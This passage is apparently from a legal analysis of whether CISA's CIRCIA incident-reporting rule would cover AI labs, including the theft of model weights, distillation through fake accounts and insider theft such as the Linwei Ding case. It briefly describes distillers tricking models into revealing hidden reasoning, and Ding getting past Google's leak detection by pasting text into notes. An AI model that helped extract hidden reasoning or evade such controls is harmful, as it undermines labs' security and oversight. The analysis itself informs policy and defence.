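Neither CyberScoop nor Covington reports any comment from an AI lab. The closest is from Henry Young, senior director of policy at the Business Software Alliance, a trade association whose members have included OpenAI. He told CyberScoop that industry was optimistic that CISA would ask for only a few of the most important pieces of information. His comment was about what reports must contain, not who must file them. A large lab might well also focus on the content of reports, because it would be awkward to tell CISA that its systems are not important enough to cover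 while telling customers and governments that they will transform the economy.

An unnamed industry source cited AI as a reason to rethink the rule, telling CyberScoop that AI had "fundamentally changed the playing field" since CISA began its work. They also referred to a "mythos class environment", after Anthropic's Mythos models. The source meant that AI had changed how quickly people can find and respond to threats, and did not argue that CISA should cover the companies that build it.

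### Three possible final rules

#### CISA keeps the size criterion

Anthropic and OpenAI would remain covered even if CISA multiplied the revenue ceiling for software publishers by ten, because both labs would still exceed it.

CISA could also meet Leigh's objection by covering only companies that are large and also meet a sector criterion. A lab would then be covered only if it met a sector criterion, just as if CISA had dropped the size criterion.

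#### CISA drops the size criterion and keeps the sector criteria

A large lab would still be covered while it knowingly supplied the federal government. Its coverage would depend on its customers, which makes little sense for the theft of model weights. A lab that lost its last federal contract would no longer qualify as a federal supplier, but its weights would be just as valuable to a thief.

CISA might also narrow the federal supplier test. A minimum contract value would exclude the labs' $1 chatbot offers to civilian agencies, but their Pentagon agreements would exceed any likely minimum while they lasted. An exemption for products sold in the same form to the public would exclude ordinary chatbot subscriptions, but probably not work to adapt a model for the military.

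If a lab had no federal customers, its coverage would depend on the criterion for software with privileged access, which arguably includes its agents. If CISA limited that criterion to the categories on NIST's list of critical software, OpenAI would be more likely than Anthropic to be covered, because it makes a web browser, one of those categories.

#### CISA covers only owners of systems that deliver critical services

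A rule limited to companies whose systems keep essential services running would probably not cover a standalone lab. CISA rejected a similar limit in 2024, but in February it reopened part of the question by asking whether to use other lists of entities alongside or instead of its own criteria.

A final rule based on the list created under Executive Order 13636 would be very unlikely to cover AI labs. In that 2013 order, President Obama told DHS to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could have catastrophic regional or national effects. Section 9 forbids DHS to include commercial information technology products or consumer information technology services, and Claude and ChatGPT fit that description. A newer list might include a lab, because the 2024 National Security Memorandum tells CISA to identify "systemically important entities", whose failure could cause serious harm across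 the country. That list is not public, so outsiders cannot check whether it includes any labs.

A lab might argue that it belongs on such a list, or the government might add it, because other companies depend on its models. If enough hospitals and banks built their daily work around one model, an outage could interrupt services that people need. The argument gets stronger as more organisations rely on AI, although many customers could switch to a competitor's model.

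Even so, a test based on essential services would miss the main danger of stolen weights. Copying a model doesn't interrupt customers' use of it, and the harm comes later, from what the thief does with the copy.

A narrower rule would be more likely to cover a lab inside a large cloud company than an independent one. Hospitals, banks and government agencies run their systems on Google's cloud, so Google would have a much stronger claim to be delivering a critical service. If CISA continued to cover whole corporations, Google would have to report the theft of a Gemini model from its AI division, while Anthropic would not have to report the theft of Claude.

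| Possible final rule | Large standalone lab (Anthropic, OpenAI) | Lab inside a cloud company (Google DeepMind) |
|---|---|---|
| Size criterion kept | Covered | Covered |
| Size criterion dropped, sector criteria kept | Covered while it supplies the federal government; otherwise arguable | Covered |
| Only owners of systems that deliver critical services | Probably not covered | Probably covered if it is a division of the parent |

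Of the two narrower versions, the one without the size criterion looks more likely, since CISA asked directly about dropping it and many speakers supported that. An industry source told CyberScoop that conversations with CISA suggested the rule would be smaller and simpler, and that the agency might build on it later. But Wiley Rein's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* says it is still unclear how much CISA changed the proposal before sending it to the White House.

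### Whether CISA could name AI labs

CISA could remove most of this uncertainty by writing a sector criterion for AI developers. The best legal support for one is in 6 U.S.C. § 681b(c)(1), where Congress listed the three considerations on which CISA must base its description of covered entities.

The first two, the harm a compromise could do and the likelihood of an attack, fit AI labs well. A foreign government has an obvious motive to steal a leading model, which would be a valuable military and economic asset.

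The third is harder to apply. CISA must consider how far damage, disruption or unauthorised access to a company "will likely enable the disruption of the reliable operation of critical infrastructure". Congress said this includes access to "sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information or penetration testing tools or techniques". Penetration testers break into a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses. Congress may have been thinking of companies such as FireEye, a security firm that disclosed in December 2020 that hackers had stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences.

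Some AI models can now do much of this work. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it said had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The model could also write working exploits for such flaws. Anthropic considered it too dangerous for general release and gave access to selected organisations so that they could fix their software first. Both penetration testers and a thief who copied its weights could use such a model.

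The words "sensitive cybersecurity vulnerability information" fit even better, because a lab that uses its model to search for flaws will hold records of many that nobody has fixed. An intruder who copied those records would not need the model to find the flaws. Anthropic said in April that more than 99% of the flaws it had found were still unpatched.

The argument has limits because the word "likely" requires more than a possibility that a thief would attack a power grid. Running a large model takes expensive hardware, and operators may fix their systems before the thief can use the model. The danger also fades as other developers release models with similar abilities. A model that is only good at writing ordinary code would be a much weaker example than Mythos.

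The best reply is that these considerations only guide CISA and do not themselves cover anyone. Congress did not say how much weight each one should carry, so CISA could accept everything said here about Mythos and still decide that other companies matter more. The argument for coverage is useful for persuading CISA to name AI labs and for defending that choice in court.

CISA would still need a workable definition of an AI lab. It could count the computing power used to train a model, which is fairly easy to measure but is a weak indicator of what the model can do. It could instead test how well models find and exploit flaws, which is closer to what Congress wrote but would require an agreed test and someone to run it. CISA would also have to place labs within an existing sector, presumably information technology, because it cannot create a new sector by itself.

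Adding such a criterion to the final rule would carry some legal risk. Courts generally require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, meaning that the public could have anticipated it and commented. Anthropic and OpenAI would have a weak argument that they couldn't have anticipated coverage, since the proposal already covered them as large companies, but a small research lab that the proposal left out would have a stronger one.

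### How a lab could challenge its coverage

Less than three months after CISA published the proposal, the Supreme Court made it easier to challenge agencies' readings of statutes. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it overturned the rule that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

CISA would still have an advantage in court on most questions about who is covered. The Supreme Court recognised in *Loper Bright* that Congress can leave a matter to an agency's discretion, and Congress did so here by letting CISA's director define a covered entity. A judge would check that CISA stayed within the statute and explained its choices reasonably. A lab that merely disagreed with CISA's choice of revenue ceiling would probably lose.

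A challenger would do better to attack CISA's reading of the limits themselves. Congress required every covered entity to be "in a critical infrastructure sector", and a judge would decide what that phrase means without deferring to CISA. If the judge concluded that it covers only companies that own or operate critical infrastructure, a standalone lab might not be covered even under a broad final rule. CISA told commenters in 2024 that Congress chose a wider phrase, which is a good answer. A challenger could also argue that the size criterion is not "based on" the three considerations. CISA would reply that its reasons for the criterion address two of them, harm and the likelihood of attack.

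Once CISA publishes the rule, a lab or its trade association could sue in federal district court and ask the judge to set aside all or part of it. If the judge struck down only the size criterion, whether the rule covers a large lab would again depend on its federal customers and its software. The usual time limit for suing is six years. Since *Corner Post v. Board of Governors* (2024), that period begins when the rule first harms the plaintiff, so a lab founded in 2030 could still sue.

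Alternatively, a lab could refuse to report, ignore a subpoena, and wait until the Attorney General takes it to court to argue that it is not a covered entity, but this is riskier. In *Endicott Johnson v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court held that a judge should enforce a Labor Department subpoena without first deciding whether the law covered the part of the business under investigation. A lab could answer that Congress allowed CISA to subpoena only covered entities, but it might have to hand over the information before anyone decided whether it was covered. Congress also told CISA to provide an appeals procedure for subpoenas, which may give a lab an earlier chance to object.

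Reporting would cost most labs less than suing. A lab that doubts it is covered can report voluntarily and keep the same protections. Trade associations are therefore more likely to sue than any single lab, especially associations whose members have no other federal reporting duty.

### Adding AI labs later

If the final rule leaves AI labs out, CISA could add them later by amending it under section 681b(b)(3). An amendment limited to AI labs should take less time than the original rule because CISA would not have to design the reporting system again. The amendment would probably need another White House review, though.

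CISA probably could not skip the public comment stage in an emergency. Agencies can ordinarily issue a rule without notice if they have good cause, but Congress specifically required CISA to publish a proposal before amending this rule. If a foreign government stole a model from a lab the rule did not cover, CISA would probably need many months to extend the reporting duty to other labs. The new duty would apply only to later incidents, so CISA would have to rely on the first lab to report the theft voluntarily.

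## Theft of model weights by outside hackers

Under the 2024 proposal, a covered lab would almost certainly have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights, even if all its services kept running. CISA treats a meaningful theft of data as a substantial loss of confidentiality, which is enough to make an incident reportable. The final rule could exclude such thefts if CISA limits reporting to incidents that affect critical services or systems.

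Suppose a foreign intelligence service breaks into a lab covered by the final rule and spends nine nights copying the weights of its best model to a server abroad. The lab's chatbot keeps working for customers, and the intruders delete no files.

### The four impacts

The theft is a cyber incident under the statute because the intruders actually compromised the secrecy of information on the lab's systems without lawful authority. Orders from the intruders' own government would hardly count as lawful authority. CISA proposed an exemption for authorised government activity, but only for federal, state, local, tribal and territorial bodies in the United States.

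A reportable cyber incident must also be substantial, which under the proposal means it leads to at least one of four impacts on the covered entity.

| Impact | CISA's examples | The stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| Substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or network | A large data breach; a flood of traffic that makes a service unavailable for an extended period | Met, because the intruders copied secret files |
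| Serious impact on the safety and resiliency of operational systems and processes | A higher risk of a chemical release; false emergency alerts | Not met, because the lab's systems work as before |
| Disruption of the ability to do business or deliver goods or services | Ransomware that locks a company out of its industrial controls | Not met, unless the lab shuts systems down in response |
| Unauthorised access through a compromised supplier or hosting provider (the third-party prong) | A tampered software update | Met only if the intruders got in that way |

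The second and third impacts do not cover the theft because they concern the victim's own operations. CISA uses NIST's definition of safety, which is freedom from conditions that can cause death, injury, or damage to property or the environment. A stolen model that helps hackers attack hospitals could well create such conditions, but it would affect the hospitals' systems, and the lab's would still be running normally.

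The lab's response could trigger the third impact. If the lab takes its servers offline to hunt for the intruders and customers lose access for a day, CISA would count the disruption even though the lab chose it, because the lab would not have shut down without the break-in. A lab that investigates without interrupting its service needs to consider only the first impact.

### Why the loss is substantial

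CISA uses NIST's definition of confidentiality, "preserving authorized restrictions on information access and disclosure", which expressly includes protecting proprietary information. It therefore covers trade secrets as well as customers' personal data. The proposed definition of a substantial cyber incident refers to the confidentiality of a system or network, not of the data on it, but CISA says that a large data breach or other "meaningful exfiltration of data" would typically qualify.

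CISA did not define "substantial". It said that whether a loss is substantial will probably depend on its type, volume, impact and duration, and that the sensitivity of the data and the number of people affected also matter.

Most of these factors point towards reporting. Weights are among the most sensitive data a lab has, and their loss is permanent. The volume is also large, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about a terabyte.

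The lab's best argument against reporting is that the theft directly affects few people, since weights are not customer data. CISA said that incidents affecting fewer people are less likely to be substantial. But under section 681b(c)(2)(B) of the U.S. Code, CISA must also consider people "indirectly affected or potentially affected", which could include anyone the thief later uses the model against. CISA also did not set a minimum number of victims for reporting.

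The break-in would probably be reportable even before the hackers took any weights. CISA says that persistent access by an unauthorised outsider would typically be a substantial loss of confidentiality, and that even brief access to privileged credentials could be one. Intruders who spend nine nights on a lab's research servers have persistent access and have probably obtained privileged credentials.

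#### CISA's examples

CISA also listed ten incidents that would probably qualify and five that probably would not. The tenth likely example is the "intentional exfiltration of sensitive data in an unauthorized manner for an unauthorized purpose". CISA says this could happen by compromising the systems that control who can log in, or by downloading data to a flash drive or online storage account. The example closely fits the theft of weights, and it would also fit theft by the lab's own staff.

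The tenth example does not require an interruption of service or a minimum amount of data. CISA did not define "sensitive data" there, but its proposed record-keeping rules list proprietary information as a category of stolen data, alongside classified, financial and personal information.

The five examples of incidents unlikely to qualify are much milder. They include a brief outage of an unimportant website, a stolen password that other security controls make useless, and malware that antivirus software quarantines before it runs. None involves the loss of valuable data.

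Both lists are only illustrations, and CISA said that each case would depend on its facts. The lists appear in CISA's explanation of the proposal, not in the draft regulation, so CISA could add stolen model weights to the examples in the final rule, or drop the tenth example, without changing the definition.

### How the 72 hours would run

The timeline below applies the 72-hour reporting deadline to the nine-night theft. It assumes that the final rule is in force by September 2027 and keeps CISA's proposed approach to when a company has the "reasonable belief" that starts the 72 hours.

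| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 15 September, 02:00 | Monitoring software flags large encrypted transfers from a research server to an unfamiliar address | It must look into the traffic as soon as reasonably practicable |
| Wednesday 15 September, 15:00 | Analysts find nine nights of transfers under the account of an engineer on leave, who knows nothing about them | It suspects a break-in, and arguably already has a reasonable belief |
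| Thursday 16 September, 11:00 | Logs show that the account opened the weight files before each transfer | It clearly has a reasonable belief, so the clock is running |
| Sunday 19 September, 11:00 | The lab files its first report | This is the deadline, counting from Thursday |
| Monday 27 September | Investigators find that the intruders copied the whole model | It must promptly send a supplement |
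| Tuesday 5 October | Investigators link the intruders' tools to a foreign intelligence service | It must promptly send another supplement |

The strange traffic alone does not start the reporting period. Large transfers are normal at an AI lab, and this one might be an unannounced backup. CISA accepts that a company may need some preliminary analysis to rule out innocent explanations, but it expects this to take hours, not days.

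A cautious lab would count from Wednesday afternoon. By then its analysts know that someone has used a colleague's account for nine nights, which may be a substantial loss of confidentiality regardless of what the intruder took. The deadline would then be 15:00 on Saturday, 20 hours earlier. Congress set the time limit in hours, with no exception for weekends, so the report is due on a weekend either way.

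The lab also cannot delay the start of the reporting period by waiting for its executives. CISA says that technical experts, not senior officers, would generally form the reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, which starts the period. It rejected requests to start the period only once a company has confirmed the incident, because Congress would have written "confirmed" if it had meant that.

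Companies complained about the 72-hour reporting limit at the June 2026 town halls. According to Covington, CISA answered that they can report the little they know and send a supplement later. That works reasonably well for weight theft, since the most useful early facts are how the intruders got in and what tools they used. Another lab could check its own systems for signs of the same attack long before anyone knows who was responsible.

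### What the lab would have to tell CISA

The report would cover everything on the statute's basic list, including the intruders' methods and any information that could identify them. CISA proposed to add further details. As far as it knows the answers, the lab would have to provide:

- the technical details and physical location of the affected systems, and whether any of them support US intelligence agencies
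- when the lab detected the incident, and how long the intruders had access
- samples of any malicious software
- the lab's response so far, and any law enforcement agency involved
- any known impact on national security or public health and safety

The lab would not have to hand over the weights or describe the model's abilities, but it could hardly explain the theft's impact on national security without mentioning some of those abilities. The theft of a model that finds software flaws or helps with weapons research is more urgent than the theft of one that mainly writes marketing copy.

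CISA could ask about AI models directly without amending the regulation. The proposal would require companies to supply any other information the online form asks for, and Congress exempted CIRCIA from the usual clearance process for government forms. A single question about whether the incident involved model weights would let CISA count thefts of weights.

According to Covington, some town hall speakers worried that the reports themselves would attract spies, because they combine details of companies' system architecture, defences and unfixed weaknesses. AI labs have more reason than most companies to share that worry, since a report on stolen weights would show where the lab keeps its models and how someone got to them. Congress required CISA to protect reports at least to the standard for "moderate impact" federal systems, the middle of three levels. CISA was open to suggestions for trimming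 the contents, so the final rule may require less information.

Under the proposed rule, the lab would also have to keep its evidence, including logs, forensic images, and records of how much data the hackers took, for at least two years after its last required report. If that report is the supplement of 5 October 2027, the lab would have to keep the evidence until at least 5 October 2029.

#### When the lab cannot tell how much was copied

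The lab must report even if it doesn't know whether the copy was complete. Intruders often delete logs, and encrypted traffic may show how much data left but not what it contained. Reports under the statute include the categories of information that someone is "reasonably believed" to have "accessed or acquired". If the lab reasonably believes that the intruders opened the weight files, it can report that and say it doesn't know how much they copied.

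Under the proposal, a lab must file a supplement if it can now answer a required question it had left blank, or if it learns that an earlier report was materially wrong or incomplete. Proof that the thief has a full working model would surely qualify, since CISA gives "significant new consequences" as an example of a material change. If the lab instead finds that the transfers contained only test data, it can file a supplement saying the incident was less serious than it thought.

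The lab can stop sending supplemental reports only once the incident "has concluded and has been fully mitigated and resolved". Under a strict reading, a theft of weights might never be resolved, because the thief still has the model even after the lab removes the intruders and repairs its systems. A more practical reading is that the incident ends once the lab has finished its investigation and secured its systems. It would help if CISA confirmed this in the final rule.

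### Partial copies and training secrets

Labs usually store a large model's weights as many separate files, so an intruder might steal only some of them. A few files from the middle of a model won't run by themselves. But if the thief has nearly all the files, a skilled team might be able to fill the gaps with further training, for far less than it would cost to start again.

The share of the model that a thief obtained is therefore relevant to whether the loss is substantial, but not decisive. A lab that cuts the connection after 2% of the files have left could point to CISA's fifth example of an incident unlikely to count as substantial, in which a company quickly detects and stops an intruder before "significant additional activity". But that example does not mention stolen data, and an intruder who reached the weight files has probably had the kind of access that CISA considers substantial,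 so the lab would be wise to report.

If the intruders copied encrypted files without the key, they cannot read the weights and may never be able to. The lab would have a good argument that the copying did not cause a substantial loss of confidentiality. It would still have to consider whether the break-in itself must be reported, and whether the intruders might also have taken the key.

An intruder could instead take training code, or notes on the methods that make one lab's models better or cheaper to train than another's. These thefts involve little data, since a document describing a valuable method might be smaller than a photo file. But the damage may last longer, because a training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, while stolen weights lose value as better models appear.

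Theft of proprietary methods is probably reportable under the 2024 proposal, because CISA's tenth example depends on the sensitivity of the data rather than its size, and such methods are sensitive on any ordinary reading. Labs are more likely to have difficulty recognising that a theft was serious. A lab will quickly see that losing its weights is serious, but it may not realise that an intruder who read a few hundred internal messages learned something important. CISA's director must consider how hard an incident was to recognise, so an honest mistake of this kind is unlikely to lead to a subpoena.

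CISA says that a data theft too small to count as a substantial incident by itself could become one if the thief leaks the data or credibly threatens to. The statutory exclusion for extortion would not exempt the lab, because it covers threats of disruption that are never carried out, and here the thief already has the files.

### Attempts that fail

Whether a developer must report an intrusion depends on how far the intruders got. A foreign intelligence service could come very close to stealing a frontier model without the developer having to report it.

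If the lab's defences keep the hackers out, there is no cyber incident. CISA's examples of events that typically need no report include blocked phishing emails, failed attempts to gain access, and missing passwords that the company disabled before anyone used them.

If the lab removes the intruders before they reach anything important, it has had a cyber incident, but perhaps not a substantial one. If they obtain administrator rights, find the weights and prepare them for transfer, and the lab then blocks the transfer, it probably has to report the intruders' access to its systems, even though the theft failed.

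CISA cannot add near misses in the final rule. DHS's model definition for federal agencies would have covered incidents still under investigation that "could reasonably lead to" serious harm. CISA left those words out because Congress required one of the listed impacts to have occurred. The omission weakens early warning, because a failed attack on one lab may be the best available sign that another lab is about to face the same attack. A lab can report a failed break-in voluntarily under section 681c, at least once the intruders have put its systems in actual jeopardy. It can also telephone CISA.

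### Copying a model through its public interface

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. AI labs routinely distil their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. A competitor can distil another lab's model without permission by sending it millions of questions and collecting the answers. This gives the competitor some of the model's abilities but not its weights.

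In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through over 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared. In June, Anthropic told two US senators that people linked to Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June, according to a Taiwanese news report, 台灣產經新聞網's *數萬假帳號發動「蒸餾攻擊」！OpenAI 與 Anthropic 齊防中企剽竊* (2026).

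The June figures average about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy but ordinary customer might send. This helps to explain why such campaigns are hard to spot.

In September, NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) named six companies that it said had extracted billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Anthropic separately accused seven Chinese labs of distillation. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) cautions that these disclosures do not measure how much China's wider AI industry relies on distillation.

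#### Whether anyone compromised an information system

CISA's own language is the best evidence for treating distillation as a cyber incident. In the joint advisory, the agencies say the companies used several routes "to gain unauthorized access", including resellers that hide the user's identity and proxies that evade geographic restrictions. NIST defines unauthorized access as access "without permission", and a company that opens accounts under false names to get around a ban does not have the lab's permission.

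That argument is weaker for companies that a lab had accepted as customers. 台灣產經新聞網 cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. A customer that uses its account for distillation may be breaking its contract, but it has permission to use the service. The Supreme Court made a similar distinction under a different law in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). It held that a police officer who searched a licence plate database in return for money had not exceeded his authorised access, because his job entitled him to use the database.

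Distillation probably would not be reportable under the 2024 proposal, even if the access was unauthorised. Unauthorised access alone is enough only under the third-party prong, when it comes through a compromised supplier or hosting provider. Otherwise the lab must have suffered a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability, or one of the two operational impacts. In ordinary distillation, nobody breaks into the lab's systems, and the model answers questions as designed, which is the service the lab sells. The lab loses a commercial advantage, but the weights stay secret and the service keeps running.

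Distillation campaigns come closer to being reportable when they target a model's hidden reasoning. Labs often hide some or all of the reasoning that a model produces before its final answer, partly to make copying harder, and the agencies say that distillers try to extract it. If distillers trick a model into revealing this text, they have obtained confidential information from the lab's system. Whether the loss is substantial would depend on how much they got and how useful it was.

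The other kind uses stolen credentials. ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), which summarizes an article in *The Hacker News*, mentions illegally obtained API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software to the lab. Someone who uses a stolen key clearly gains access without permission, but the main victim may be the customer, who may have to pay for that use. The lab would have a stronger reason to report if the keys also exposed customers' stored files or conversations.

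The final rule is unlikely to change this. CISA could say that extracting hidden reasoning is a loss of confidentiality, but it cannot make a breach of a lab's terms of service reportable on that basis alone, because the statute requires actual jeopardy to a system or its information. The government has also learned a good deal about distillation without a reporting duty. Anthropic published its findings voluntarily, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google work together to detect distillation campaigns through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

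### Proposals to count fewer incidents

At the town halls, several speakers objected that the proposal would cover incidents on systems that are not critical infrastructure. Covington says they feared companies would report too much and overwhelm CISA with information of little value. As with the definition of a covered entity, CISA asked for specific wording and objective tests but did not promise a change.

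The objection has some merit. A covered hotel chain would have to report a large theft of data from its marketing department, even though that data has little to do with keeping the country running.

In 2024, CISA considered limiting the reporting requirement to critical systems and decided against it. It argued that an incident on a system the company thinks unimportant can still do serious harm, and that a limit would force companies to decide in advance which systems are critical. CISA's main reason for covering many companies, that it wants to see patterns, also applies here. When CISA revised its voluntary form in November 2026, it said that better data would help it link related activity that would otherwise look like separate incidents, Mascellino reports. If one intelligence service were attacking four labs through their research networks, CISA would want reports from all four.

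For AI labs, much depends on whether CISA worded a narrower test to count only incidents that disrupt a critical service or any serious incident on a system that runs such a service.

| Incident at a covered lab | 2024 proposal | Only if it disrupts a critical service | Only if it affects a system that runs a critical service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders copy a model from research servers | Reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
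| Intruders copy the same model from servers that answer customers | Reportable | Not reportable | Reportable if the service counts as critical |
| Intruders copy training methods | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |
| The lab expels intruders with administrator rights before they copy anything | Probably reportable | Not reportable | Depends on which servers they entered |
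| A competitor distils a model through fake accounts | Probably not reportable | Not reportable | Probably not reportable |

A test based on disruption would exclude the theft of weights. A test based on critical systems would, oddly, make the same theft reportable from one group of servers but not from another. This test would be least likely to cover a lab's newest model, which may stay on research servers for months before any customer uses it and may be the one a foreign government most wants.

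Congress allowed CISA to adopt either test. Under section 681b(c)(2)(A), a covered incident must "at a minimum, require the occurrence of" one of the listed impacts. An incident must therefore have such an impact to be reportable, but CISA can add requirements. CISA reads the provision the same way.

A final rule that ignored data theft would be harder to defend. Congress listed loss of confidentiality first among the impacts, told CISA to consider the "type, volume, and sensitivity of the data", and required reports to identify the categories of information that intruders acquired. Those instructions would make little sense if only service interruptions counted. But such a rule might never be challenged in court, because the companies it excused from reporting would have no reason to sue.

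CISA could also meet the objection and still get reports of stolen weights. It could require reports only for incidents on critical systems and for thefts of proprietary technology whose loss could seriously harm national or economic security. The statute would allow this, because a theft would still have to involve a substantial loss of confidentiality to be reportable. The hotel chain would no longer have to report its stolen marketing data, but a lab would still have to report a stolen frontier model.

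## Theft of AI secrets by employees

An employee who takes a lab's secrets for a rival seldom needs to break in, because the lab has already given them access to the files. That makes the theft harder to classify under CIRCIA than a hack. A cyber incident must jeopardise a system or its information "without lawful authority", and the employee can argue that the lab gave them authority. This argument probably fails on the wording of the statute, so under the 2024 proposal a covered lab would have to report a large theft by an employee. But no court has ruled on the point, and CISA could still leave such thefts out of the final rule.

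### What Linwei Ding took from Google

Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to develop software for the data centres where it trains and runs large AI models. His job gave him access to confidential information about the hardware, software and models, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which announced the first charges in March 2024. Prosecutors said he uploaded that information to a personal account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023.

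He copied material from Google's internal documents into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs, and uploaded them. This got past Google's software for detecting leaks. According to The Wire China, which covered the trial, a Google security engineer explained that pasting the text removed details, such as the author and the original folder, that the software needed to recognise a confidential document.

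The first indictment mentioned more than 500 files. By February 2025 the number had risen to more than 1,000, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*. The Wire China puts the total at more than 14,000 pages, about 2,400 of which the government said contained trade secrets. The trade secrets covered Google's own AI chips, its networking cards, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. None of the charges concerned model weights, so for CIRCIA purposes the case resembles a theft of training methods more than a theft of a model.

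While still at Google, Ding agreed to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*.

In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. The judge threw out part of the verdict on 20 August, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Business Today (2026) reports that the judge rejected the espionage counts because the evidence did not establish that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced him to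 a year less one day in prison, two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, Miller (2026) reports. The judge also fined him $2,500 according to Miller, or $25,000 according to Business Today. Ding is appealing, and the State Department has since sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

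If the proposed rule had been in force, Google would have been a covered entity, and the theft would probably have counted as substantial because of its volume and the sensitivity of the documents. CISA's factors concern what the company lost rather than how skilfully the thief took it. That would have weakened any argument Google based on the judge's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" (quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*), or on a defence expert's view that it was implausible that anyone could rebuild the system from the documents. The failure of the espionage counts would not have mattered, because CIRCIA does not require a company to work out whom the thief meant to help.

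### Whether an employee can act "without lawful authority"

#### The case for reporting

The best argument for reporting rests on the grammar of the statute, which defines a cyber incident as an occurrence that "actually jeopardizes, without lawful authority" a system or the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information on it. The phrase "without lawful authority" qualifies the jeopardising, not the access. Google authorised Ding to read its chip designs for his job, but not to move them to a private account that it could not control. Moving them there put their confidentiality at risk.

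Congress had already written a test based on access in the main federal hacking law, which punishes people who access a computer "without authorization" or exceed their authorised access. The Supreme Court read those words narrowly in *Van Buren*, the case of a police officer who misused a licence plate database. CIRCIA also refers to "unauthorized access" in its provision on compromised suppliers, but Congress chose different words for the general definition. *Van Buren* therefore helps an employee's defenders less than it first appears to.

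Trade secret law also helps show that Ding lacked authority to upload the files. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* charges him with trade secret theft and economic espionage but not hacking, perhaps because of *Van Buren*. One of the trade secret provisions it cites makes it a crime to copy, download or upload a trade secret "without authorization" for the benefit of someone other than its owner. A jury convicted Ding of stealing the secrets in the files, so it would be odd to say that he had lawful authority to upload them.

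CISA's proposal says a substantial cyber incident includes any cyber incident "regardless of cause". This gives only limited support for covering theft by employees, because the theft must first qualify as a cyber incident. CISA's example of reportable data theft is stronger support, since it mentions downloads to a flash drive or online storage account. An outside hacker can rarely plug in a flash drive, so CISA must have had insiders at least partly in mind. Ding's uploads to an online account match the example almost exactly.

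#### The case against

The contrary argument is that misusing permitted access is a matter for the employer, its contracts and the courts. Prosecutors themselves said Ding "abused his privileged access" and broke his employment agreement and Google's code of conduct. His lawyer told the jury it was not a crime to be a bad employee. On this view, "without lawful authority" means without any legal right to access the system, and an employee with a valid password has that right until the employer withdraws it.

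The history of the definition gives this view some support. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, which governs federal agencies' own systems, defines an incident in nearly the same words but also includes violations of law, security policies or acceptable use policies. CIRCIA does not include these violations, so an employee who breaks company policy has not caused a cyber incident merely by doing so. Where applicable, CIRCIA reports must also describe information that an "unauthorized person" accessed or acquired, which sounds more like an intruder than an employee.

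Another practical objection is that many employees leave with files they should not have, and few companies would expect to tell the federal government each time a salesperson kept a customer list. Ding's lawyers told the jury that he had followed a common path for Silicon Valley entrepreneurs by looking to start a company while preparing to leave his job.

#### Which argument is stronger

The text better supports requiring a report. The missing clause about policy violations shows that a breach of policy is not enough by itself, but it does not exempt a breach that exposes secrets. The words "unauthorized person" can describe an employee who had no right to acquire the files for that purpose, or the rival who receives them. The requirement of a substantial loss also excludes most cases of departing salespeople taking files. *Van Buren* reflected a fear of making ordinary workers criminals,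 and that concern is much weaker when the only consequence is that their employer must file a confidential report.

CISA cannot remove "without lawful authority" in the final rule, because the phrase is in the statute. It could state that the phrase covers insiders, which would help companies but would not bind a judge. It could also require reports only of thefts by outsiders, since Congress let it set a higher threshold, but nothing it has published suggests that it plans to. The rule is more likely to exclude cases like Ding's by covering only critical systems, because the documents he copied came from an internal library that customers never used.

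### When the 72 hours would have started

Google learned the extent of the theft more than 19 months after the first upload and almost eight months after the last one listed in the indictment. CIRCIA allows for such delays because the reporting period starts when the company reasonably believes an incident has occurred, not when the theft happens.

The table below applies the 2024 proposal to the events described at trial, as if the rule had been in force.

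| Date | What happened | Effect on Google |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to May 2023 | Ding uploads more than 1,000 files | None, because Google does not know |
| Early December 2023 | Google notices that he has uploaded 66 files, some with information about employees | It must look into the uploads promptly |
| 8 December | Ding denies having another job and signs a statement that he has deleted any confidential files; the investigator closes the case | The period has probably not started |
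| Night of 28 December | Google hears from outside that Ding has presented a start-up in Beijing, and suspends his access | It suspects a theft |
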